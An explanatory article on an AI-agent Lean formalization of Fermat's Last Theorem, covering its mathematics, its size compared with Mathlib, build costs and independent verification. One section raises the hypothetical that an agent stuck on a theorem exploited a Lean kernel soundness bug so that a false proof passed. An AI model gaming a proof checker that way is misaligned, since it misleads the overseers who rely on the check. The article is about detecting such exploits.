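Above all of these is the opening reduction, which turns a counterexample into a Frey curve. Claude took the plan for this reduction from the Imperial College London project, which sets it out in *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The first step is to turn the counterexample into a "Frey package". One divides out common factors, so that exactly one of the three numbers a, b and c is even. Because the exponent p is odd, minus signs can move in and out of the powers, and one can rearrange the equation so that b is even and a leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. These conditions make the Frey curve behave well at the prime 2.

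After the reduction, the Imperial plan applies two deep theorems to the curve's mod p representation. Mazur's theorem implies that the representation is irreducible, while a theorem of Wiles implies that it is reducible, which is a contradiction. Claude's graph uses Mazur's theorem at the same point but reaches the contradiction through modularity and level lowering.

The parts are less separate than they look in the table. The proofs of modularity lifting and level lowering were both completed in the final minute, in the same chain of updates, so either both depended on the last unproved statement or one depended on the other.

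Claude had found such a link on the fourth day. The lifting argument needs a prime that divides the curve's discriminant to a power not divisible by p. Another agent had estimated that proving a lemma to provide one would take days, but Claude noticed that the general proof required level lowering, which the project expected to take months. The Frey curve doesn't need the general lemma, because 2 is always a suitable prime. The exponent of 2 in its discriminant is 8 less than a multiple of p, and no odd prime divides 8.

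### Small exponents, and the primes 11 and 17

Buzzard states on Xena that p must be at least 17, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's timeline, where the argument for Mazur's theorem is described as also covering p = 11. Both can be right, and a calculation that a reader can check by hand explains why.

The argument uses a modular curve called X₀(p), whose points correspond to elliptic curves with a chosen subgroup of order p. It also has two extra points, the cusps. If the Frey curve's representation were reducible, there would be a rational point on X₀(p) that coincides with one cusp modulo 3 and with the other modulo a different prime. Claude's notes name the cards for the three results that turn this into a contradiction:

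- A certain group built from X₀(p), the Eisenstein quotient, has only finitely many rational points (card 8f98bed1).
- Two different points of this finite group stay different modulo a suitable prime (4bd4a17e). Together with the first result, this forces the difference between the two cusps to be zero in the group.
- The difference between the cusps is not zero in the group (82c92ac1).

The third result isn't true for every prime. The order of the difference is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, so the difference is zero when that numerator is 1. The argument therefore works only when the numerator is greater than 1.

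| p | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p − 1)/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 | 11/6 |
| Numerator | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

From 17 onwards, the fraction is greater than 1, so its numerator is too. Below 17, the argument works only for 11. Buzzard seems to give the point from which the argument always works, while Anthropic also includes 11. Readers can check whether the Lean version covers 11 by looking at the assumptions about p in the statement of Mazur's theorem.

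On the second day, the agents also proved a separate result about points of order 19, although 19 is in the general range. They reduced the question to the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, whose only rational points are (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity. Anthropic doesn't explain why the agents needed a separate proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't depend on whether 11 is included, because the work on regular primes covers all the small cases. A prime p is regular if it doesn't divide the class number of the number system obtained by adding a pth root of 1 to the rational numbers. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails in that system. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all regular primes.

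The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67, as Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2023) note, so either Kummer's theorem or Claude's argument would be enough for the primes from 17 to 31. Kummer's theorem could not replace the main argument, because it covers only regular primes and infinitely many primes are irregular.

Two papers cover the Lean version of Kummer's theorem, and Buzzard's link leads to the earlier one. In its conference version, *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes* proves only the "first case", in which p divides none of a, b and c. Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025) give the complete proof in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, including Kummer's lemma, which they describe as the main obstacle. Anthropic credits this later work, and the 2025 paper is the one to read alongside the code for the small exponents.

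## Comparing it with Mathlib and earlier formalizations

According to Anthropic, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing Wiles's proof around 2005. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Formal proofs have since become much quicker to produce, especially after AI systems began to write them.

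### Earlier formalizations

Most of the older large formal proofs took years. *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) lists the best-known ones by the year they were finished. The four-colour theorem was followed in 2012 by the Feit–Thompson theorem, about finite groups with an odd number of elements, and in 2014 by the Kepler conjecture. In 2022, Johan Commelin and others finished the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a result by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in a new theory called condensed mathematics.

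Gonthier also led the formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem. Both of his proofs are in Rocq, another proof assistant. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes each as similar in size to Rocq's Mathematical Components library, which has 150,000 lines.

A Fourier series builds a function out of sine waves. Carleson's theorem says that, for a very broad class of functions, the series converges to the function at almost every point. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a group project that proved a much more general theorem and derived Carleson's from it. The paper ranks the project among the largest formalizations in mathematics. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) from the same month gives the length of a "massive group project" as 35,600 lines, mostly written by people. This is probably the Carleson project, though the post's preview text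 doesn't name it.

In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem, which estimates the number of primes below a given number more precisely than the ordinary version. Poiroux (2025) explains in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* that people wrote the detailed plan and added intermediate steps when Gauss got stuck. Gauss took about three weeks, while an earlier Lean project on the prime number theorem had taken about 18 months, though Jason Rute pointed out in the same discussion that the people on the earlier project were learning Lean as they went. In 2023, Terence Tao and more than 20 others also took only three weeks to formalize a new result in additive combinatorics, finishing before the paper was submitted. After the prime number theorem work, Math Inc. formalized results on sphere packing, and people have since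 been cleaning up that code.

Other AI projects set out to formalize whole textbooks. Josef Urban's *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes one such project. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues formalized a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines, and Chen and colleagues compared that project with their own. Gloeckle also worked on Atlas, a library that Rammal, Patel and colleagues produced from 26 textbooks using thousands of agents (*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, 2026).

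The longest of these earlier and parallel projects is OpenAI's AI-written proof, released with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) gives a combined size for this code and the code for a similar result about the related Euler equations. Lean Pool is an archive of formal proofs that AI agents maintain. On 9 September 2026, five days after the Fermat release, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed the Navier–Stokes papers and said that the Fermat proof had "hardly caused a stir".

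| Project | Makers | Time | Proof assistant | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | Gonthier | finished 2005 | Rocq | about 150,000 | Baanen and colleagues; Rothgang |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | Gonthier and others | finished 2012 | Rocq | about 150,000 | Baanen and colleagues; Rothgang |
| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | Hales and others | 2003–2014 | HOL Light, Isabelle | – | Bailey |
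| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Commelin and others | finished 2022 | Lean | – | Rothgang |
| Carleson's theorem | Group project | June 2024–July 2025 | Lean | probably 35,600 | *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*; theHigherGeometer |
| Strong prime number theorem | Math Inc.'s Gauss, with people | about 3 weeks | Lean | – | Poiroux |
| General topology | Urban, with AI | 2 weeks | Megalodon | 130,000 | Urban |
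| Combinatorics textbook | Gloeckle and others, with AI | 30,000 agent runs | Lean | 130,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| Atlas, 26 textbooks | AI agents | published May 2026 | Lean | 500,000 | Rammal and colleagues |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler | OpenAI's AI | by September 2026 | Lean | 641,073 | Ilin |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude agents | 11 days | Lean | about 13 million | Anthropic |

A dash stands for a missing line count. The Fermat code is about 20 times as long as the Navier–Stokes code, almost 90 times as long as either of Gonthier's proofs and more than 360 times as long as the Carleson project. These ratios are only order-of-magnitude comparisons, because a line of Rocq and a line of Lean don't contain the same amount of proof.

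The table leaves out the Imperial College project because it is unfinished. Claude couldn't find a reliable size for it, but *Verification Overview*, an undated, tool-generated report, lists 917 definitions and 1,688 theorems, 29 of which still contain a `sorry`. Its summary gives no line count.

Small AI projects have become quick too. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents on Prove2Me, using three personal Claude subscriptions, formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days. This is the theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

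### The size of Mathlib

Mathlib began in 2017 and has grown every year since.

| Date | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 284,441 (455,152 in the whole repository) | Lean community's *2021* |
| End of 2021 | 473,644 (745,259 in the whole repository) | Lean community |
| August 2025 | 1.9 million | Baanen and colleagues |
| October 2025 | about 2 million | Rothgang |
| 21 September 2026 | 2.33 million | Ilin |

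In the first two rows, the smaller number covers only source code in the main folder, excluding comments. The last row includes comments and blank lines, if Ilin counted Mathlib the same way as Lean Pool.

Between August 2025 and September 2026, Mathlib grew by about 430,000 lines, or 23%. Ilin describes its growth as linear and attributes this to strict human review. At that pace, Mathlib would take about 28 more years to reach the Fermat code's current length.

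With 2.33 million lines for Mathlib, the claim that the Fermat proof is "over 5x" its size is easy to test:

| Part of the Fermat code | Lines | Multiple of Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 to 13.5 million | 5.6 to 5.8 |
| Without generated boilerplate | 10.5 million | 4.5 |
| Without boilerplate or verbatim copies | just under 8 million | about 3.4 |

The claim is correct for the whole code but not for the part without boilerplate. Claude's "six times" is the same ratio rounded up.

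Leaving out comments, by contrast, raises the ratio of the Fermat code's length to Mathlib's, because Mathlib has many comments and the Fermat code has almost none. At the end of 2021, comments made up 19% of Mathlib's combined source and comment lines. If that share still holds, Mathlib has at most 1.9 million lines without comments, and the whole Fermat code is about seven times as long.

A reader can also compare the code with the exact version of Mathlib it uses. Once Lean has downloaded the dependencies, this command counts Mathlib's lines:

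```
find .lake/packages/mathlib/Mathlib -name '*.lean' -print0 | xargs -0 cat | wc -l
```

Adding `grep -v '^ *$' |` before `wc` leaves out blank lines. For a fair ratio, the count of the Fermat code should leave them out too.

Mathlib is smaller than two other libraries of formal mathematics. Baanen and colleagues give 3.7 million lines for the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 4.8 million for the archive of Isabelle proofs, about half of whose articles verify algorithms. With Mathlib, the total is 10.8 million lines. The Fermat code is longer than all three combined, but slightly shorter than that total if boilerplate is excluded.

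### Lines per declaration

A declaration is a named item in the code, such as a theorem, lemma or definition. The number of lines per declaration is a rough measure of how compact the code is.

| Code | Lines | Declarations | Lines per declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, October 2025 | about 2 million | 346,000 | 6 |
| Atlas | 500,000 | 45,000 | 11 |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler | 641,073 | 48,626 | 13 |
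| Lean Pool | 3,228,485 | 193,862 | 17 |
| Fermat, without boilerplate | 10.5 million | 562,500 | 19 |

The Mathlib figures are from Rothgang, the Atlas figures from Rammal and colleagues, and the Lean Pool and Navier–Stokes figures from Ilin. An undated snapshot of the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 328,000 declarations, and dividing 1.9 million lines by that number gives the same density for Mathlib.

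The totals follow different counting rules, and the differences are large enough to affect the comparison. Mathlib's total includes 116,000 definitions, many of which Lean generated automatically, adding declarations but no lines. Lean Pool's total leaves out generated declarations. The Fermat total counts only theorems and local lemmas, but its line count also includes definitions. Even within one library, the ratio depends heavily on which lines are counted. At the end of 2021, Mathlib had 97,708 definitions and theorems, with an average of 4.8 source lines each, or 7.6 if all lines in the repository are counted.

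Dividing by theorems alone is fairer. Mathlib has 2 million lines for 230,000 theorems, or 8.7 lines per theorem, while the Fermat code has 19 lines per theorem without boilerplate and 24 with it. Excluding comments would lower Mathlib's figure to about 7, assuming they make up the same share of the library as in 2021. Depending on these choices, the Fermat code uses between two and three and a half times as many lines per theorem as Mathlib.

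Lean Pool contains 102 projects with AI-written proofs, 70 with human-written proofs and 39 with both. Its number of lines per theorem can only be estimated. About 72% of the declarations on its website are theorems or lemmas. If that share holds for the whole archive, Lean Pool has about 23 lines per theorem, close to the figure for the Fermat code with boilerplate included. The Fermat code is therefore long-winded compared with Mathlib, but not compared with other recent projects.

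Three large projects in Lean Pool can be compared under one set of rules. People wrote the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which has 55,430 lines and 7,522 declarations, or about 7 lines per declaration. AI wrote the classification of compact surfaces, which has 18 lines per declaration, and the Navier–Stokes code, which has 13. The AI projects again have about twice as many lines per declaration as the human one, though three projects on unrelated subjects are weak evidence.

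A low density doesn't necessarily mean better code. Splitting a 60-line proof into three 20-line lemmas lowers the average from 60 lines to 20 without shortening the code.

### A library and a single proof

Mathlib's contributors write with future proofs in mind. Rothgang explains that Mathlib is a single library because any part of mathematics could be useful in combination with any other, so the parts have to be compatible. Contributors often generalize existing theorems. One of Mathlib's automatic checks helps by flagging assumptions that a proof never uses, since the theorem is also true without them.

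Claude itself warned that six times the lines is not "more mathematics". Its agents needed each theorem to be only strong enough to help prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they proved theorems such as Ribet's only in special cases. In Mathlib, a general version would serve everyone who needs the theorem.

Gauss's code for the prime number theorem contains a small example of the difference. David Renshaw ran an automatic search on the code and found that one lemma, about derivatives on convex sets of complex numbers, follows immediately from a more general one in Mathlib. The search also found a lemma that duplicates one elsewhere in the project.

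When many proofs in Mathlib need the same fact, they all use one theorem. The Fermat code often repeats the fact in each file that needs it. Lean Pool is somewhere in between, since its projects are independent, but within them about half of the declarations are used by at least two others, according to Ilin. Nobody has published this figure for the Fermat code.

Size is therefore a poor measure of how useful Mathlib and the Fermat code are. A mathematician who needs a standard fact about polynomials will probably find it in Mathlib in a general form. For something Mathlib lacks, such as Néron models, they would look in the Fermat code and would have to check whether the version there is general enough.

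### What Lean users expected in 2025

Pitkänen asked in *How long will the proof be when completed?* (2025) how many lines a finished formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might have. The question came from the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to prove facts about whole numbers in Lean and has Fermat's Last Theorem as an unbeatable final level. Pitkänen wondered whether someone could eventually beat it by typing in the whole proof.

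Niels Voss answered that this depends on what one counts. Mathlib had about 2 million lines at the time, and Voss guessed that the proof would need at least 1 million of them. This guess can't be compared with the 13 million, because Anthropic's count leaves out Mathlib. Voss didn't guess how much new code the proof would need.

Voss also explained that definitions shorten a proof by letting it refer to a complicated object by name instead of describing it each time. Voss suggested that without definitions, Wiles's proof might have more characters than there are atoms in the known universe.

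Geoffrey Irving's answer came closest to what happened. Irving expected the distribution of possible lengths to be strange, because a proof by people might be fairly short but there was some chance of an extremely long one by machines. Most of the expected length came from cases in which automation produced very "un-golfed" proofs. Lean users call shortening a proof as much as possible "golfing".

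Two weeks earlier, in the discussion about Gauss, Rute had doubted that its approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem. Gauss's project had only about 30 definitions, all basic, and Rute expected that a proof needing many new ones would be "a very different beast". Buzzard was also unsure how well AI would handle definitions, but said he would be "elated" if Math Inc. finished the theorem before he did. Less than a year later, Claude's agents wrote the definitions for their proof themselves.

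### Why the code is so long

Part of the length is unavoidable. Besides Hecke algebras and Néron models, Mathlib lacked modular curves and their Jacobians, finite flat group schemes and Tate curves. Anyone formalizing this route would have to build them, at least in the form the proof needs.

Another Prove2Me project, the formalization of the textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, gives an idea of how much code this might take. It has 151,000 lines for about 500 pages, or about 300 lines per page. At that rate, the 10.5 million lines of the Fermat proof, excluding boilerplate, would correspond to 35,000 pages, far more than the "thousands of pages" that Buzzard mentioned. Some of the gap is probably because research papers skip more steps than textbooks do and rely on older work that Mathlib may also lack, but papers would have to skip a lot of steps to explain a gap this large.

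The style of the code is another reason. If the 562,500 proved results took 8.7 lines each, as in Mathlib, the code would have 4.9 million lines instead of 10.5 million. Removing the roughly 40% of statements that are exact repeats would bring it down further:

| Version of the code | Lines |
|---|---|
| As released | about 13.5 million |
| Without boilerplate | 10.5 million |
| With Mathlib's number of lines per theorem | 4.9 million |
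| Also without repeated statements | 2.9 million |

By this estimate, nearly four-fifths of the code comes from boilerplate, style and repetition, with style contributing the most. The remaining 2.9 million lines would still be more than all of Mathlib. The estimate is very rough, because it assumes that the repeated results are of average length and that people would have divided the mathematics into equally small steps. They might have used fewer steps, since Adam Topaz noticed that most lemmas in the plan for Gauss would be implicit in an ordinary proof. But people writing for Mathlib would also have proved more general theorems, which could take more code.

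Participants in the discussion about Gauss pointed out other signs of machine style. Matthew Ballard remarked on its "monster proof bodies" and asked how much memory better abstractions would save. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for Lean's `structure` and `class` commands, which bundle related data and assumptions under one name, and found none. He thought a human team would have introduced some to organise such a large project. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa disagreed that this was the AI's fault, because in his experience AI systems write abstractions when told to.

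Claude's agents did write definitions, so these observations don't carry over directly. A reader can repeat Nuccio's search on the Fermat code:

```
git grep -hE '^(structure|class) ' -- '*.lean' | wc -l
```

The repetition comes partly from Prove2Me's layout, which hides local lemmas from other files. The two AI-written projects from Lean Pool, on compact surfaces and Navier–Stokes, suggest that AI reuses less code than people do even without this obstacle. Their declarations use an average of 10 or 11 others from the same project, compared with 18 in the human-written Gödel project. In other ways, Prove2Me may have reduced the amount of code. Anthropic credits the platform's searchable descriptions with helping agents reuse theorems and find a simpler route through the proof.

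Finally, the agents had little reason to shorten their proofs. Prove2Me accepts a correct proof of any length, and in an eleven-day run, shortening a finished proof took time away from unfinished ones. Mathlib's contributors, by contrast, have to get their code past reviewers and automatic checks, some of which flag steps that do nothing.

Shortening the proofs afterwards might help less than expected. AI agents regularly shorten the code in Lean Pool, with some help from human contributors. Ilin lists five changes to the archive that together removed 113,721 lines, or 3.5% of its current size. The same percentage of the Fermat code would be less than half a million lines. Lean Pool's agents may not have found everything, but these changes mostly simplify existing proofs. Reducing the Fermat code to close to 3 million lines would also require merging repeated lemmas across tens of thousands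 of files and replacing the settings that keep each proof working.

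## Building the code and checking the proof

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so its "proved" mark on 17 August was not final confirmation of the whole proof. That night, a Claude agent told the project's readers that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The agent planned to confirm that each proof matched its card and used no axioms other than Lean's three and the statements of its own children. If every theorem follows from its children and the graph has no loops, then the theorems without children are true and, working upwards, so are all the others. The team then built the whole tree as a single Lean project, which made that argument unnecessary.

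Someone who has downloaded the code can repeat the check in four steps.

| Step | What it rules out | Who reports having done it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the final statement with a trusted one | A proof of the wrong theorem | Anthropic, Buzzard |
| Build the code | Files that Lean doesn't accept | Anthropic, Buzzard |
| List the axioms | A hidden `sorry` or an extra assumption | Anthropic, Buzzard |
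| Run a second kernel | A proof that passes only because of a bug in Lean's kernel | Anthropic |

Buzzard did the first and third steps with comparator, a tool that combines them.

### The statement

In a November 2026 blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard writes that saying a computer has checked a theorem in Lean carries real information, but that AI-written code has to pass some tests first. The first test is whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical one. He gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails this test because it forgets to exclude 0. Claude's statement does exclude 0. Lean accepts the faulty version as a statement even though it is false, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

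Few recent AI projects are as easy to test in this way. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so its statement fits in four lines and uses nothing outside Lean and Mathlib. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and a reader of its final statement has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had checked all of them. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

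Mathlib's own version of the theorem assumes that a, b and c are not 0, where Claude's assumes that they are greater than 0. For natural numbers, these are the same condition, and the step from one version to the other is short:

```lean
example : FermatLastTheorem :=
  fun n hn a b c ha hb hc =>
    fermat_last_theorem n hn a b c
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero ha) (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hb)
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hc)
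```

The first line names Mathlib's statement. The rest applies Claude's theorem and converts each "not 0" into "greater than 0". The released code contains its own version of this step.

### The build

Buzzard's second test is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at the proof, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can run programs and AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The build succeeded on that machine.

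The usual commands for a project that depends on Mathlib are:

```
lake exe cache get
lake build
```

The first downloads a compiled copy of Mathlib, and the second compiles everything else. Anthropic says a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine like the one Buzzard used.

Buzzard reported on Xena in September that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Much of the difference is due to length. The code has 13.4 million lines, which is 5.8 times as many as Mathlib if Mathlib has 2.33 million, or 5.4 times as many if it has 2.5 million, the figure given in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Dividing 20 by these ratios shows that an average line of the Fermat code takes about 3.4 to 3.7 times as long to compile as a line of Mathlib. Without the boilerplate, the figure is between four and five.

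These estimates depend on the comparison machine. If 5 hours and 52 minutes is 20 times Mathlib's build time, Mathlib would take about 18 minutes. But in the April 2026 talk *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, Ullrich (2026) gave a time of 9 minutes and 30 seconds on a large server, and the Fermat build takes 37 times as long as that. Buzzard's ratio is the better one because he seems to have measured both builds on the same machine.

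At least two things probably make the Fermat code slower per line than Mathlib. One is the number of files, because Lean has to start up and load the imports for every file, however short. Ullrich counted 8,312 Mathlib files, with a median length of 186 lines, and more than 60,000 Fermat files, with a median of 63. Per file, the Fermat code takes only about 2.7 times as long as Mathlib.

The other reason is that some of the proofs take a lot of computation to check. Lean measures work in "heartbeats", which count memory allocations, and stops when a proof exceeds the limit. According to Claude, the project's general limit is 20 times Lean's default. About 11,700 files, nearly a fifth of the total, override it, some with limits as high as 2,000 times the default and some with no limit. The matching version of Mathlib contains five such overrides. An agent may have raised a limit as a precaution,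 so a high limit doesn't prove that a file needs that much work, but it does mean that the agents didn't have to find faster proofs.

### Who can afford it

A university group or a person with a cloud account can repeat the build. Renting a machine of this size costs roughly $5 to $10 an hour, so a build costs about $30 to $60. The later checks add to that cost, but Anthropic hasn't published how long they took.

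It is harder to estimate the time on a smaller machine. Limperg (2025), in *Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2*, timed Mathlib on rented machines:

| Cores | Time to build Mathlib |
|---|---|
| 16 | 30 min 17 s |
| 32 | 17 min 58 s |
| 64 | 12 min 49 s |
| 96 | 11 min 38 s |
| 192 | 12 min 51 s |

Mathlib builds hardly any faster with more than 64 cores, probably because many files can't compile until the files they import have compiled. This may slow the Fermat proofs less, since Prove2Me's layout was designed to let them compile independently. If the Fermat build kept all 96 cores busy, it would take about 35 hours on 16 cores, some 70 times as long as Mathlib. "Nearly 20 times" could therefore be too low for an ordinary workstation.

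Memory is the bigger obstacle. Buzzard's experience suggests that an ordinary machine doesn't have enough, though 500 gigabytes may be more than the build needs. Nobody has published the minimum. Someone with a laptop can still try `lake build` followed by the name of a single module, which compiles only that file and the ones it imports.

Renting a machine would also make the outside check more independent, because Buzzard ran his on Anthropic's hardware. There is no reason to suspect that this affected the result, but someone else could rule it out for less than the price of a train ticket to a conference.

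### The axioms and comparator

Once the code has compiled, a reader can import the file that contains the final theorem and add this line:

```lean
#print axioms fermat_last_theorem
```

The answer should list Lean's three standard axioms and nothing else.

This is enough for code written in good faith, but not for code that might have been written to deceive, because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Custom proof commands are a common, harmless example. A malicious metaprogram could change how Lean interprets the statement or tamper with the checks. Lean's official manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, recommends comparator as the "gold standard" in such cases, but describes it as necessary only when the risk is high, as in a competition with large prizes.

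Comparator works in stages:

1. The reader writes the statement in a separate file, the challenge.
2. Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it loads this data and runs every step through Lean's kernel again.
4. It confirms that the theorem has the same statement as the challenge and uses only permitted axioms.

Any metaprograms in the proof run in the second stage, where they can't reach the later stages. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the challenge file needs only the line `import Mathlib` and the statement of `fermat_last_theorem`, with `:= by sorry` in place of a proof. The `sorry` is harmless because comparator takes only the statement from this file. The file imports none of Claude's code, so Claude's definitions and notation can't change what the symbols mean. Anthropic used a reference file of the same kind.

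Comparator also needs a settings file, whose format is on its page at Reservoir, the index of Lean packages:

```
{
    "challenge_module": "Challenge",
    "solution_module": "FINAL_MODULE",
    "theorem_names": ["fermat_last_theorem"],
    "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
    "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

`FINAL_MODULE` stands for the module that contains the final theorem.

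The guarantee has conditions, and one is easy to break by accident. According to an older copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the user must not have compiled the proof before, because doing so could have altered the challenge file. The user must also control the project's build settings, which here come from Anthropic. A careful reader should therefore read those settings and then run comparator on a fresh copy of the repository, not the copy from the previous step.

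### The second kernel

Comparator normally relies on Lean's own kernel. Setting `enable_nanoda` to `true` adds nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. The two kernels follow the same rules but share no code, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

Anthropic ran nanoda with small changes to make it faster. It has published the changes and says they don't alter the rules for accepting a proof. Buzzard doesn't mention nanoda in his September post, and the example on Reservoir has it switched off, so his comparator run may have used only Lean's kernel. If so, Anthropic's report is the only evidence for the result from the second kernel, although anyone with a large enough machine can test it.

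### Which version of Lean

The version matters because Lean's developers fixed several serious bugs in July and August 2026, around the time of the run. Anthropic's documents state that the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 in August, but they don't specify whether this means 4.33.0 or 4.33.1. The repository records the exact version in a one-line file:

```
cat lean-toolchain
```

There is indirect evidence that the proof uses Lean 4.33.1. According to The Next Web, Buzzard reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness issues in the version that the proof uses. This rules out 4.33.0, in which OpenAI's models found bugs that 4.33.1 fixed.

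### Bugs in Lean

A soundness bug lets Lean accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof is enough to prove any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the kernel has a soundness bug, its acceptance of a proof is no longer conclusive.

The risk was known before the summer. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a checker written in Lean itself, explains that the kernel had been extended with large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and a faster way of reading fields from a data structure, and that some soundness bugs "crept in during the process". The 2026 bugs include at least one in each of these areas.

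| Fixed in | What was wrong | What catches a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | A missing check on certain hidden definitions | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | A missing check in nested inductive types | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Stored results of equality tests could affect later ones | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | A faulty test for whether something is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not the nanoda of the time |
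| 4.33.1 | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Bugs in old versions of a large-number library | Kernels that don't use this library |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | Two ways of running a string function gave different answers | The list of axioms |

The details come from the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026) and Lean 4.33.1 (2026), and from Trail of Bits for the last row.

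The bug in the second row attracted the most attention. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested if the definition uses the type inside another one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. When the kernel processed a nested definition, it discarded unused parameters without checking them, so an invalid term there could go undetected. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited this bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix within an hour.

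Kumar's false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked but had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. He concludes that a second kernel is still a good safeguard as long as both programs are current. He also calls the flaw in Lean's kernel a programming mistake, not an error in Lean's theory.

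Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, discusses the theory behind Lean in his October essay. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the type theory's rules would therefore be a problem for set theory too. The translations don't rule out mistakes in the program that applies the rules. Still, Hales wrote after all the bugs in the table had become public, and he includes Fermat's Last Theorem in his list of formalized theorems without reservation.

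### Whether the bugs affect this proof

The bug that Trail of Bits found doesn't affect Claude's proof. It is outside the kernel, and exploiting it requires `native_decide`, a command that accepts the result of running a compiled program as correct and adds an axiom for that assumption. Claude's proof uses only the three standard axioms, without the fourth that appears in the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

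The kernel bugs are harder to rule out because a proof that exploits one shows no extra axiom. The whole proof is probably not a trick, since an agent that could prove a contradiction would not have needed 29,511 theorems. A more realistic worry is that an agent stuck on one theorem exploited a bug to prove it, which would also undermine every theorem that depends on it. The agents reviewed one another's statements before working on them, but they relied on Lean to check the proofs.

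Buzzard looked for signs that the proof exploited the July bugs. Doing so would take a metaprogram that passes a specially built definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal input checks would reject it. He asked an AI agent to find every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about 100 lines, which Buzzard read and found to define a convenient proof command. He considers it extremely unlikely that a hack completed the proof, because the code plainly develops the mathematics it needs.

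His search depended on an AI agent not missing anything. A text search is cruder but easy to repeat:

```
git grep -nE 'addDecl|run_cmd|run_elab|run_meta|by_elab|native_decide' -- '*.lean'
git grep -nwE 'elab|elab_rules|macro|macro_rules|unsafe' -- '*.lean'
```

These commands search for the most common ways of running a metaprogram or bypassing the normal checks. The second should find at least part of the proof command that Buzzard read. Any other result is worth inspecting.

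Lean's kernel and nanoda shared the faulty test for propositions, so a proof that exploited this bug could in principle have passed both kernels in August. The release notes don't say that exploiting it requires a metaprogram, and Anthropic doesn't identify the version of nanoda it used. Nothing suggests that Claude's proof exploits the bug, and an agent would be very unlikely to write a term that does so by accident. Running comparator again with Lean 4.33.1 and a current nanoda would settle the matter. This would require a rented machine and probably no more than a few days.

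## Reading the definitions, statements and proofs

Running these checks doesn't require reading any proofs, but a mathematician who wants to understand the argument has to read at least some of the code. Some parts of it are much easier to read than others.

| Part | Is it readable? |
|---|---|
| Final statement | Yes. It has four lines and is about whole numbers. |
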